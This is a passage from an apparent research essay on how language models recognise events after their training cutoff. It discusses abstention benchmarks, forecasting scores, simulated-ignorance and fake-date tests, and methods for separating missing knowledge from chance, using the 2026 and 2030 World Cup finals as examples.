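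Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a longer system prompt, which increased abstention. It told every model that its knowledge ended in December 2023 and to respond "I don't know" if it lacked enough evidence to answer. The prompt referred to a conversation with someone from "the above date", but the only date in it was the cutoff. A model following these instructions could know when its training text ended and still be unable to tell whether an event shortly after that date had happened.

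### Labels that expire

Whether a model should abstain depends on three dates, as in the World Cup example. A benchmark that stores a single yes-or-no label with each question leaves out two of them.

| When the event falls | Correct response | Correct reason for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's cutoff | Answer, if the model knows the result | None needed |
| After the cutoff but before the question | Abstain | The result exists, but the model has not learned it |
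| After the question | Abstain | There is no result yet |

Suppose someone wrote the question "Who will win the 2026 World Cup?" in 2023 and labelled it "future unknown". When the final was played on 19 July 2026, the correct reason for abstaining changed from an open outcome to a missed event. The label stayed right for any model with an earlier cutoff, so a benchmark that ignores reasons would not capture the change. The label is wrong for a model trained on text from August 2026. If that model correctly answers "Spain", the benchmark counts the answer as a failure to abstain.

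Some questions stay open because they don't name a date. "What will be the top-performing stock in 10 years?" is as hard to answer in 2026 as it was in 2023, because the 10 years start when the question is asked. Deng and colleagues used a version that names 2030, so it will have an answer once that year's trading ends.

It is harder to predict when questions about open problems will become outdated. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. A question about whether the hypothesis was true would have fitted the "unsolved problem" category until October 2026, when Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that AI systems had refuted it. A model with a June 2026 cutoff that calls the hypothesis an open problem is now giving outdated information, but its answer would count as a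 correct abstention if the question kept its old label.

The hypothesis was false all along, although nobody had proved it false, whereas the winner of the 2030 World Cup is not yet determined. Before October, everyone's uncertainty about the hypothesis was epistemic, and now only people and models that missed the news are still uncertain. Grouping unsolved problems with future events mixes questions that more research could answer today with questions that nobody can settle until the events happen.

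The FreshQA labels have the opposite problem for older models. AbstentionBench uses answer lists from October and December 2024, but Meta gives Llama 3.3 70B a cutoff of December 2023. Spain won the men's European Championship in July 2024, replacing Italy as champions. A question about the current champions would have the same answer on both lists, so it would be labelled answerable, even though the result came seven months after the model's cutoff. If Llama abstained, the benchmark would count that as unnecessary caution.

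The same dates may be too early for newer models. Anthropic's stated cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4 is January 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came later. If Pan and colleagues used the default lists from 2024, the training text of the models they tested probably included some of the changes labelled stale. Gemini 3's low rate of abstention could then partly reflect facts it had learned. But some of these answers change so often that they will have changed again since, so abstaining on them may still have been right.

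Inspect Evals instructs users to choose one FreshQA list from before a model's cutoff and another from after it. This requires a reliable cutoff, but a model's effective cutoff can vary by subject, so even well-chosen dates will leave some questions mislabeled.

### A test that would separate the two cases

A better test would ask the same question twice and change only the date in the system prompt. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, the question could be "What was or will be the result of the men's World Cup final on 19 July 2026?" One prompt would give the date as 1 July 2026 and the other as 6 December 2026. Both dates come after the cutoff, so nothing in the training text shows either to be false.

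On the July date, a good response would explain that the match has not taken place. On the December date, it would explain that the match should be over and that the result is available elsewhere. "I don't know the result" would be true on both dates but would earn no credit for explaining why the model doesn't know.

One way to score the test is to compare how often the model treats the event as over under each date:

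discrimination = p(treats it as over, if the date is after the event) − p(treats it as over, if the date is before the event)

A perfect model has a discrimination score of 1, and a model whose response does not depend on the date scores 0. Suppose a model abstains every time but describes the match as over in 60% of the December conversations and 50% of the July ones. It would have perfect recall on AbstentionBench's measure but a discrimination score of 0.1.

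Researchers could then vary the wording to see whether the model is relying on the verb.

| Wording | Prompt dated 1 July 2026 | Prompt dated 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who will win the final on 19 July 2026?" | It has not taken place | It should already be over |
| "Who won the final on 19 July 2026?" | It has not taken place | It should already be over |

A model that relies on the date should give the same reason in both rows, while one that relies on the verb would treat the final as still to come whenever the question uses "will" and as over whenever it uses "won". The Stanford study of verb tense gives reason to expect some of these errors, since several models could state the year given in the prompt but used tenses that fit a different year.

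The test would need many events, some only days from the stated date and others months or years away. The pairs that Deng and colleagues wrote are at least 30 years apart, but a model could tell 2003 from 2033 and still confuse last month with next month. The test would also need events from before the cutoff, to check that the model doesn't abstain on everything. Because organisers can postpone scheduled events, a response should get full credit for saying that a match "was due to take place" before the stated date. If the prompt contains no date, the best response may be to say that the match might already be over.

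Human graders would need to check the reasons for abstention, at least on a sample. The 88% agreement in AbstentionBench only covers whether a response was an abstention, and a judge that identifies abstentions well could still be poor at recognising why the model abstained.

None of the benchmarks described here compares abstention on missed events with abstention on open outcomes. The closest is a task from Deng and colleagues, which gave models an unknown question and asked them to choose whether it was unknown because it was about the future, lacked information, contained an error or was ambiguous. On one test set, Vicuna's average F1 score was only 0.13, although it had scored 0.90 at recognising questions about the future as unknown. After extra training on explanations, its average rose to 0.45. These averages cover all four reasons, so they do not show how well the model identified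 questions about the future.

The list had no option for an event that the model had missed. It did include "known question", meaning one whose answer people can know, with the example "Who is the current President of the United States?" If a model's training text ends before the latest inauguration, the answer to that question depends on an event the model missed.

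## Does a stated probability show which kind of uncertainty the model has?

A model can give a probability instead of abstaining. "There is a 15% chance that Spain won" is more informative than "I don't know", and researchers can score it once they have the result. But 15% may be a reasonable estimate whether the final was played after the model's training cutoff or is still to come, and the usual ways of scoring forecasts don't distinguish between these cases.

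### Two coins with the same score

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it with a cup, and will toss another fair coin tomorrow. A forecaster should give each coin a 50% chance of heads. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. Over 1,000 covered coins and 1,000 future tosses, about half of each will be heads, so the forecaster is equally well calibrated on both.

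The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes an event to degree p but states q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Their expected score is then p(1 − p), whether or not the event has already happened. This is 0.25 for each coin. If a model gives Spain a 15% probability of having won in 2026 and a 15% probability of winning in 2030, its expected score is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 for each final.

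The difference appears when the forecaster can look something up before answering. Lifting the cup takes the expected score for the first coin to 0, but no search will reveal how tomorrow's coin will land. In general, the expected score after a search is

p(1 − p) − Var(p′)

where p′ is the forecaster's probability after the search, and Var(p′) measures how much p′ could vary with what the search finds. If the search gives the answer, p′ will be 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), and the expected score is 0. If the search finds nothing relevant, p′ stays at p and the score does not improve.

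A search can also help a little with an open outcome. Suppose news since June about injuries and new coaches is equally likely to raise the model's probability for 2030 from 15% to 25% or lower it to 5%. The variance of the updated probability is then 0.01.

| Event | Stated probability | Expected score without a search | Expected score after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on the covered coin | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
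| Heads tomorrow | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spain won in 2026 | 15% | 0.1275 | 0 |
| Spain win in 2030 | 15% | 0.1275 | 0.1175 |

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that an experiment could remove. An experiment can be a web search or a question to the user. On this definition, the kind of uncertainty depends on the tools available. A model without a search tool can't reduce its uncertainty about the 2026 final by itself, but it can ask the user, who can look up the result.

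### Is one probability enough?

Some statisticians would deny that the two coins involve different kinds of uncertainty. Subjective Bayesians, such as Bruno de Finetti, treat a probability as a degree of belief, not a property of the coin. Someone who knew exactly how tomorrow's coin would leave the thumb could predict the result better than chance, so uncertainty about that toss also comes from missing information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the coin to argue that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is clear only within a particular model of the situation.

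Decisions seem to support the subjective view. For example, a shop owner might be deciding whether to order shirts that celebrate a Spanish World Cup win. The batch costs £2,000 and will sell for £10,000 if Spain win and for nothing if they don't. With a 15% probability of a win, expected sales are £1,500, so she should not order. The calculation is the same for 2026 and 2030. If she must decide now, with no further information, one probability is all she needs.

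But she can usually also search, wait or hedge, and she can't choose between these from "15%" alone. For the 2026 shirts, she can search before ordering. She has a 15% chance of finding that Spain won and making a profit of £8,000, so the search is worth £1,200. For the 2030 shirts, a search today is worth only £250, because half the time the news raises the probability to 25% and the expected profit to £500. She would do better to wait until after the final, if the printer can deliver quickly enough. If not, she could hedge by paying a small deposit for the right to order later.

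A subjective Bayesian can accept this without accepting that there are two kinds of uncertainty. Whether or not chance is real, the shop owner needs the model to give her a second probability, that a search today would settle the question. It is close to 100% for the 2026 final and close to zero for the 2030 final.

### Choosing between answering, searching and declining

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked models about open outcomes, such as whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher in 30 days. Models could give a forecast, search the web, or decline on the grounds that no tool or analysis could settle the question. The prompt included the date and a note that the search tool could not return information about future events.

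Across 12 models, the share of responses that gave a forecast rose from 6.5% with the question alone to 54.0% when a panel of professional-looking data was added, but the stated probabilities barely changed. In another experiment, invented data had almost the same effect as real data. Models gave a forecast 24.5% of the time with no panel, 36.8% with the invented panel and 37.6% with the real one.

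When Aggarwal asked the models to classify each question before acting, they called it unknowable 90% of the time and then gave a forecast for only 0.4% of those questions. The models could often recognise an open outcome when asked, but this judgement did not reliably guide their choices unless the prompt asked for it, and a reader could not have inferred it from the probabilities.

The study did not include events that had already happened but came after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its answerable questions were about numbers in the panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, so the model didn't need to search. In three of the four subject areas, every unknowable question also contained the word "will" and no answerable one did. So the results don't show whether a model would search for the winner of the 2026 final but not for the 2030 winner.

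### Telling a model to forget

Most evidence about models' probabilities comes from forecasting research, where the main practical problem is waiting for results. Researchers often avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved. The model still has to forecast any outcome that came after its cutoff. For earlier outcomes, some researchers tell the model to answer as if it knew nothing after a chosen date, a method called simulated ignorance.

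In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can ignore what they learned after a given date when told to. They gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Some had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and the rest were meant to have resolved after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the models had complied, they should have scored about the same on both groups.

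The instruction closed only 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training text covers elections and wars so heavily. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The models' Brier scores averaged 0.11 on outcomes from before their cutoffs and 0.24 on later ones. Those averages seem to come from runs without the instruction, since the gaps with it were smaller, at 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length.

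The models' written reasoning gave little sign of the problem. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, over 98% of the explanations didn't mention anything after the chosen date, yet the gap remained.

Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model had seen resolved, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23, so DeepSeek's advantage in late 2024 probably came from having learned some of the outcomes. But the models differ in other ways, and comparing a single pair can't rule out other explanations.

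The paper did not perfectly separate known from unknown outcomes. One of its examples of an unknown outcome is whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the probability at 45% and cited a report from 25 November 2024. That report came before the model's January 2025 cutoff, but almost two years after the date the model was supposed to stop at.

### What the jump at the cutoff shows

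When Li and colleagues plotted scores by quarter, GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at its own, later cutoff. If the questions had become harder at some point, both models should have done worse at the same time. The declines at separate cutoffs are therefore good evidence that the models had been using outcomes learned in training.

A worse Brier score after the cutoff is not evidence that a model recognised what it was missing. Suppose two models remember every outcome before the cutoff and give it a probability of 95%, for a Brier score of 0.0025. After the cutoff, their training text gives no reason to favour either of two outcomes. One model recognises this and gives each outcome 50%, while the other picks one arbitrarily and gives it 90%. Both models' average scores get worse, although only the first recognised that it lacked the information.

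| After the cutoff | Stated probability | Score the model should expect from its own probability | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that it has no information | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Does not recognise it | 90% | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Both models' scores jump, and the overconfident model's score jumps more. To test whether a model's stated probabilities reflect how little information it has, researchers need to compare those probabilities with its results after the cutoff, not just measure the drop in accuracy.

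Even the model that answers 50% has shown only that it has the right degree of uncertainty, because it would give the same answer about an event that had not happened yet. In another of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the probability that any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. It used a rate of about one signing a month, which gives a probability of 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, and settled on 67%. June 2025 was over by the time of the test, and no country had signed, but the calculation would have been the same if the month had still been in the future.

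Comparing scores before and after a cutoff gives weaker evidence than a jump at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the outcomes could not have been in their training data. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 on a Brier-based scale. The paper attributes this to training data that covers the circumstances of an event soon after the cutoff better than those of an event a year later. *FOReCAst* (2025), which included older models, found no clear decline with distance from the cutoff, so the effect may depend on the models and questions.

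The effect of recency should fade gradually, so an abrupt change at the cutoff is more likely to come from learned outcomes. Zhang and Stadie looked for such a jump in four models by comparing them with models that had later cutoffs. They found no significant jump, but their test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. A separate comparison with forecasts that related models had made in real time found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5.

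They also showed why small traces of an outcome matter. If learned information moves a forecast halfway from where it would otherwise have been to the correct answer, the error halves and the squared error falls by 75%. A forecast can therefore improve greatly from traces of an outcome that the model does not state, or perhaps could not recall if asked.

But having an outcome in the training text does not guarantee a better forecast. Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. On markets that resolved by the end of 2024, before any of their cutoffs, the four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220, where lower is better. They scored slightly better, between 0.183 and 0.192, on markets that resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

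The paper treats the later group as unknown to all four models, but it lists cutoffs after 30 June 2025 for three of them. Only Claude Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, had a clean test, and its score also improved, from 0.211 to 0.183. The models may not have remembered the results of many small markets. The two groups may also differ in difficulty. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b should expect a score of b(1 − b), so scores can change with the mix of questions even when skill doesn't.

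### Prompted cutoffs

Simulated ignorance works better when a question is directly about what the model should forget. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues told three models that their memory ended before a given year and counted how often this changed their answers in the intended direction. The prompt worked for about 82.5% of factual questions, such as who was US president at the time, and 70.0% of questions about words that had gained new meanings.

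Simulating an earlier cutoff worked for only 19.2% of questions where the event to forget was a hidden cause. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff in 2018 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, as planned. To do so, it has to ignore both the pandemic and the actual date of the Games.

Two reasoning models did much better on these questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. Li and colleagues found larger gaps for reasoning models, but the studies measured different things. A model can pass the Olympics question by working out that the exercise calls for "2020". Forecasting requires probabilities that have not moved towards the true outcome at all, which is harder to achieve and to check.

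Asai, Lin and colleagues (*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, 2026) improved the results by having the model first restate its simulated cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On questions with a hidden cause, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 57% to 74%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 29%, perhaps because it led the model to recall later facts. The starting rate of 57% is surprisingly high, since Gao and colleagues measured 14% for GPT-4o with the same basic prompt. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer without a simulated cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

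A prompt can also move a model's apparent cutoff forwards. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, GPT-4o first answered that there was no public record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, one month later than the official date, it correctly answered that the two leaders had met on 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting in October. Either way, the model could give more detail about the event than its first answer contained.

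### Changing only the date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, designed a way to detect a model's knowledge of later events without asking the model about them. In *Fake Date Tests*, they gave three models the latest US interest rate, inflation rate and economic growth rate, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the real date, such as 15 May 2005, and the other gave the same figures with the date 15 February 2030. In both versions, they told the model to ignore anything it had learned about the world after May 2002, three years before the real date.

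A model that followed this instruction could use only the figures and some general economics, so its forecasts should be about the same for both dates. The researchers collected 100 forecasts for each version at 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and none of the three models passed.

The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. For November 2008, the figures were 0.8% growth, 3.7% inflation and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession. With the 2030 date, they gave more weight to inflation and forecast higher interest rates and growth. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations did not always mention the crisis, and many would have seemed reasonable to someone who had not seen the forecasts for 2030.

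In another version of the test, the instruction allowed the models to use knowledge up to the date of the forecast. They failed this too, but the result is harder to interpret because it could come from permitted knowledge of the economy at the time or from knowledge of what happened next.

A model might also respond to the date itself. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for different dates up to 2035, which the models could know nothing about. These forecasts also varied, and Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the season, but the differences were mostly smaller than those between real and fake dates. The tests therefore give good reason to distrust the models' forecasts of past events, but they don't prove what caused any particular forecast.

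### Resolved questions as substitutes for open ones

Testing a model only on events after its cutoff avoids the need to make it forget, but according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, choosing questions that have already resolved can still reveal the answers. If a 2025 test includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because the question has resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. If a question about whether something will happen before 2036 has already resolved, it has probably happened. The paper reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection and 10% in another gave away their answers this way.

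Searching creates another problem, because a search engine may rank even old pages according to later interest. When the researchers limited a search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

Forecasting researchers work hard to remove such clues. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs and gave the models a search tool limited to earlier pages. A second model screened the search results for later information, but an audit still found some in 1.5% of the results that remained. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar method for training on past events, in which the model sees only news from before a chosen date and another system supplies the outcome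 afterwards.

These methods stop the model from looking up outcomes, so an event it missed resembles one that is still open. This makes sense for measuring forecasting skill. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for such tests, even accepts outcomes that were already settled on the forecast date, as long as they were not yet public. But good scores on these tests can't show whether a model knows that an answer exists.

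No published study seems to compare models on resolved and unresolved questions when both concern events after the cutoff. The closest is *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), which describes a system that generated possible future events and estimated their probabilities. Some of the events had already happened. The paper discards those forecasts as invalid before measuring calibration, so it does not compare them with the others.

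This is hard to test, partly because nobody can score a forecast on an open question until the question resolves. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that live tests use unresolved questions so that models can't recall the outcomes, but that each question becomes unusable for this purpose once its answer is known.

Researchers could make a comparison before the outcomes are known, because it would not need Brier scores. They could run the World Cup test with the July and December dates and also ask the model for a probability. The model could reasonably give Spain a 15% probability both times, since the date alone is almost no evidence of which team wins. If the model could also choose whether to search, it should look up the result when the date is December. When the date is July, it could search for team news but should not expect to find the winner.

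## Can methods that split uncertainty into two kinds detect the cutoff?

A probability does not show how well founded it is. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) quotes the example of a weather forecaster who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% without much confidence because she has little data. Some methods try to distinguish such cases by reading a model's internal values or measuring how its guesses change. If a method found that a model's 15% for Spain came from missing knowledge for the 2026 final but from chance for the 2030 final, it would show that the 2026 final had already been played.

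Two methods from 2024 come close to this aim for language models. Neither paper tests its method on missed events and open outcomes, so the results for the two finals below follow from the definitions, not from measurements.

### A larger model as the reference

Someone who knows Swedish geography will complete "Vänern is the largest lake in" with "Sweden", so a model that is unsure of the next word lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many words would fit, and learning more would not narrow them down to one. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to tell these two situations apart. They measured a model's uncertainty by its entropy:

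H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum covers every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and p is the probability the model gives each one. Entropy is 0 bits when the model gives one token all the probability, and 3 bits when it splits the probability equally among eight tokens.

Nobody knows the true probabilities in ordinary text, so the researchers used a larger model as a reference. They ran a small and a large version of Meta's LLaMA on the same Wikipedia articles and picked out the tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and as "aleatoric-like" if the two models' entropies were within 0.1 bits of each other.

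They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the small model's internal values as input, to predict these labels without access to the large model. They balanced the labels overall and after each preceding token, so that the probe could not succeed just by learning which words tend to come before an unpredictable one.

| LLaMA 7B, with LLaMA 65B as the reference | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
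| Probe, on Wikipedia | 0.93 | 85% |
| Best cut-off on the small model's entropy alone | 0.54 | 55% |
| The same probe, on computer code | 0.79 | 72% |
| Probe on Wikipedia, with in-between cases included | 0.83 | 75% |

AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random epistemic token above a random aleatoric-like one, so guessing scores 0.5. The small model's internal values contain information about which tokens a larger model would predict confidently, and some of it carries over from encyclopedia articles to code.

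The researchers also tried a method that needs no large model. They took one of the small model's own guesses, presented it as the answer in a separate document, and asked the model again. A model that lacks knowledge should be more likely to copy the hint. The method gave an AUC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but was little better than chance for Pythia, another family of models.

### When the reference missed the match too

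Suppose a model with a June 2026 cutoff has to complete "The winner of the World Cup final on 19 July 2026 was". It gives six teams 15% each and a seventh 10%, for an entropy of 2.8 bits. A larger model with the same cutoff may contain far more information about football, but its training data doesn't include the result either. If its entropy is about the same, the method attributes the uncertainty to chance, just as it does for the 2030 final.

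Now suppose the larger model's training text runs to November 2026. It gives Spain a 99% probability of winning the 2026 final, and its entropy is below 0.1 bits. The small model's uncertainty about the final now counts as epistemic, even though neither the small model nor the match has changed.

Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, describing the aleatoric-like group as a "catch-all bin" that includes tokens where both models lack knowledge. Their data may contain missed events, because they chose Wikipedia articles created after the models' cutoff to make sure the large model had not memorised them. An article about a tournament held after the cutoff would report results that neither model had seen.

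A reference with a later cutoff would help, but only for events before that cutoff. A probe trained with the November 2026 reference might learn to treat events from July to November 2026 as knowable and everything after that as chance. In March 2027, it would then classify an event from February as chance, even though the result was already public.

A search engine is closer to an up-to-date reference. If several independent reports name the same winner, the match is over, but by then the model has the answer and the label is unnecessary.

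### Letting a model copy an answer

Looking at someone else's exam paper helps a student who doesn't know the answer, but not an expert. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method. The method collects two independent answers to each question and trains a model to predict both, with the first answer given as input when it predicts the second. How much the model relies on the first answer shows how much of the relevant information it hadn't learned.

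Coins show how this works. A model that knows a coin is fair gives heads 50%, and seeing one toss land heads doesn't change its prediction for the next. Now suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time, half land heads 10% of the time, and the model can't tell them apart. It still starts at 50%. After seeing heads, it should raise its prediction to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The paper's measure of missing knowledge about an answer y is

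V = p(y first) × [p(y second, after seeing y first) − p(y first)]

For the fair coin, V is 0. For the biased coins, it is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5), or 0.16. That equals the squared distance between the model's 50% and the true chance of 10% or 90%, since 0.4² = 0.16.

Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a model is calibrated at predicting pairs, V equals the average squared gap between its probability and the true one. They call a model "second-order calibrated" if its estimate of this gap is correct. The result also limits how often the model can be far off. For example, among coins to which the model gives a 50% chance of heads with a V of 0.0005, at least 95% must have a true chance between 40% and 60%.

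They also define a confidence score for each answer:

C = p(y first) / p(y second, after seeing y first)

A score of 1 means that seeing the answer made the model no more likely to repeat it. For a calibrated model, the share of answers that a truthful source would never give is at most 1 minus the average score.

The method did well in three experiments:

- **Ambiguous images.** More than 50 people had labelled each image, and the model had to predict how their labels would divide. The error in its estimates of its own ignorance was 0.009, against 0.039 for the best existing method.
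- **Digits of pi.** A small language model learned to make true statements about individual digits, with early digits coming up more often in training. It had learned that the 236th digit is eight, and "That's eight" scored 1.0. It had not learned the 2,506th digit, and "Sure, that's six" scored 0.25. False statements were generally slightly rarer than the limit allows, although a few garbled answers had scores in the thousands, which a calibrated model would never produce.
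- **A frozen lake.** A model learned routes from experts who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. When the patch was hidden from the model, the method rejected routes across the lake and kept those around it.

### Two reports of one match

To apply this to the 2026 final, suppose two people each report the winner in December. The model gives Spain 15%. Given that the first person answered "Spain", it should assign a probability near 100% to the second giving the same answer. V is then 0.15 × (1 − 0.15), or 0.1275, and the confidence score is 0.15, so the method correctly identifies a lack of knowledge in the model.

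But two reports of the 2030 final will also agree after the match. If the model starts at 15% for Spain, V is again 0.1275 and the score is again 0.15. The method measures whether answers to the same question vary, and reports of a single match agree whether the match is past or future.

The same is true of the covered coin and tomorrow's toss, since two witnesses to either toss will agree on the result. The method detects chance only if the two answers come from separate tosses, and the 2030 final can be played only once.

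Researchers could use pre-match previews instead of reports. If a model already knows how often pundits pick each team, reading one preview won't help it predict the next, so V is close to 0 for both finals. That would show that the model knows the range of opinion, but it wouldn't show whether either final has a result.

| What the method compares the model with | 2026 final | 2030 final |
|---|---|---|
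| A larger model with the same cutoff | Chance | Chance |
| A larger model with text up to November 2026 | Missing knowledge | Chance |
| Two reports written after the match | Missing knowledge | Missing knowledge |
| Two previews written before the match | Chance | Chance |

Only the larger model with the later cutoff separates the finals, because that cutoff falls between them.

The guarantees are also limited to new questions of the same kind as the training questions, and a model can't train on pairs of reports about events after its cutoff. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea from pairs to larger groups of answers, with similar guarantees. It too needs several independent answers to each question, but a match has only one result.

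### Comparing models with different cutoffs

A more recent paper, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), measures how much one model's answers vary when researchers repeat a question. It combines this with a measure of how far the model's answers differ in meaning from those of other models, and treats disagreement between models as a sign of missing knowledge. The combination worked better than the first measure alone, but the paper warns that it can underestimate missing knowledge when the models have similar training data. This could happen with models that share a cutoff, since they have all missed the same events.

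Comparing models with different cutoffs could reveal more. Suppose five models are asked who won the July 2026 final, three with cutoffs before it and two with cutoffs after it. The later two should both answer "Spain", while the earlier three may name different teams or decline to answer. For the 2030 final, the answers should vary regardless of cutoff, so disagreement alone is not a sign of a missed event. The sign is agreement that begins at a particular cutoff. No published method seems to use this pattern to label individual questions, although Li and colleagues made a similar comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

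*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) makes such a comparison over a much longer period. It tests models trained only on historical text on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, measuring how badly they predict the wording. Each model's errors begin to rise around its cutoff. This can help locate a cutoff, but it requires a description of what happened, which nobody can write yet for the 2030 final.

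Refusals can also distort the results of any method that measures how much answers vary. If a model declines a question in nearly the same words each time, a method that treats refusals as ordinary answers could report low uncertainty even though the model doesn't know the answer. In the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, models declined between 13% (Gemma 3 4B) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions about news from after their measured cutoffs.

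### Conflicting definitions

Some researchers think the division itself is the problem. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty contradict each other and stop making sense in a conversation. In one of their examples, a model has narrowed the probability of an event to either 0 or 1 but has not determined which. Lewis's sleeper is in this position after the noon coin toss.

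If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, it is at its maximum. If it depends on how many possibilities remain, it is close to zero, since there are only two. If it means distance from the training data, the example doesn't give enough information to determine it.

The most common formula uses disagreement:

total entropy = average entropy of each possibility + disagreement between possibilities

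The first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty and the second represents epistemic uncertainty. When asked whether Spain won in 2026, a model with information that the match is over should assign 15% credence to a chance of 1 and 85% to a chance of 0. Each possibility has zero entropy, so all 0.61 bits come from the disagreement between them. If the same model assigns all its credence to a 15% chance that Spain wins in 2030, all 0.61 bits come from the average entropy.

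The formula therefore labels both cases correctly, but only because the model already encoded which match was over. Without the correct date, a model has no basis for setting the 2026 chance to 0 or 1.

The formula is also difficult to apply to a large model. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that the disagreement term is impractical to calculate at that scale, and uses an approximation. Another common approach is to train several versions of a model and compare them. But versions trained on the same text would probably all give Spain about 15% for both finals, so the method would find little disagreement and attribute the uncertainty about both finals to chance.

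Even when researchers can calculate both terms, the two may measure the same thing. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments across a wide range of methods in which the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Estimates of chance detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of missing knowledge did.

Papers on language models also define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty differently. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as ambiguity in the question. Neither question about the finals is ambiguous, so by that definition both involve missing knowledge. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) associates epistemic uncertainty with tasks such as mathematics and aleatoric uncertainty with forecasting. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) sorts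 wrong answers by tone, calling confident ones epistemic and hesitant ones aleatoric. A hesitant wrong guess of France for 2026 would count as aleatoric, although the model's problem was missing information. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division "too crude" for language models.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes starting from a decision and asking how far new data would reduce its expected loss. The reduction depends on which new data the model could receive, as with the shop owner's web search.

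| New text the model could read | 2026 final | 2030 final |
|---|---|---|
| More text from before its June 2026 cutoff | Still uncertain | Still uncertain |
| Text up to 6 December 2026 | Settled | Still uncertain |
| Text up to the end of 2030 | Settled | Settled |

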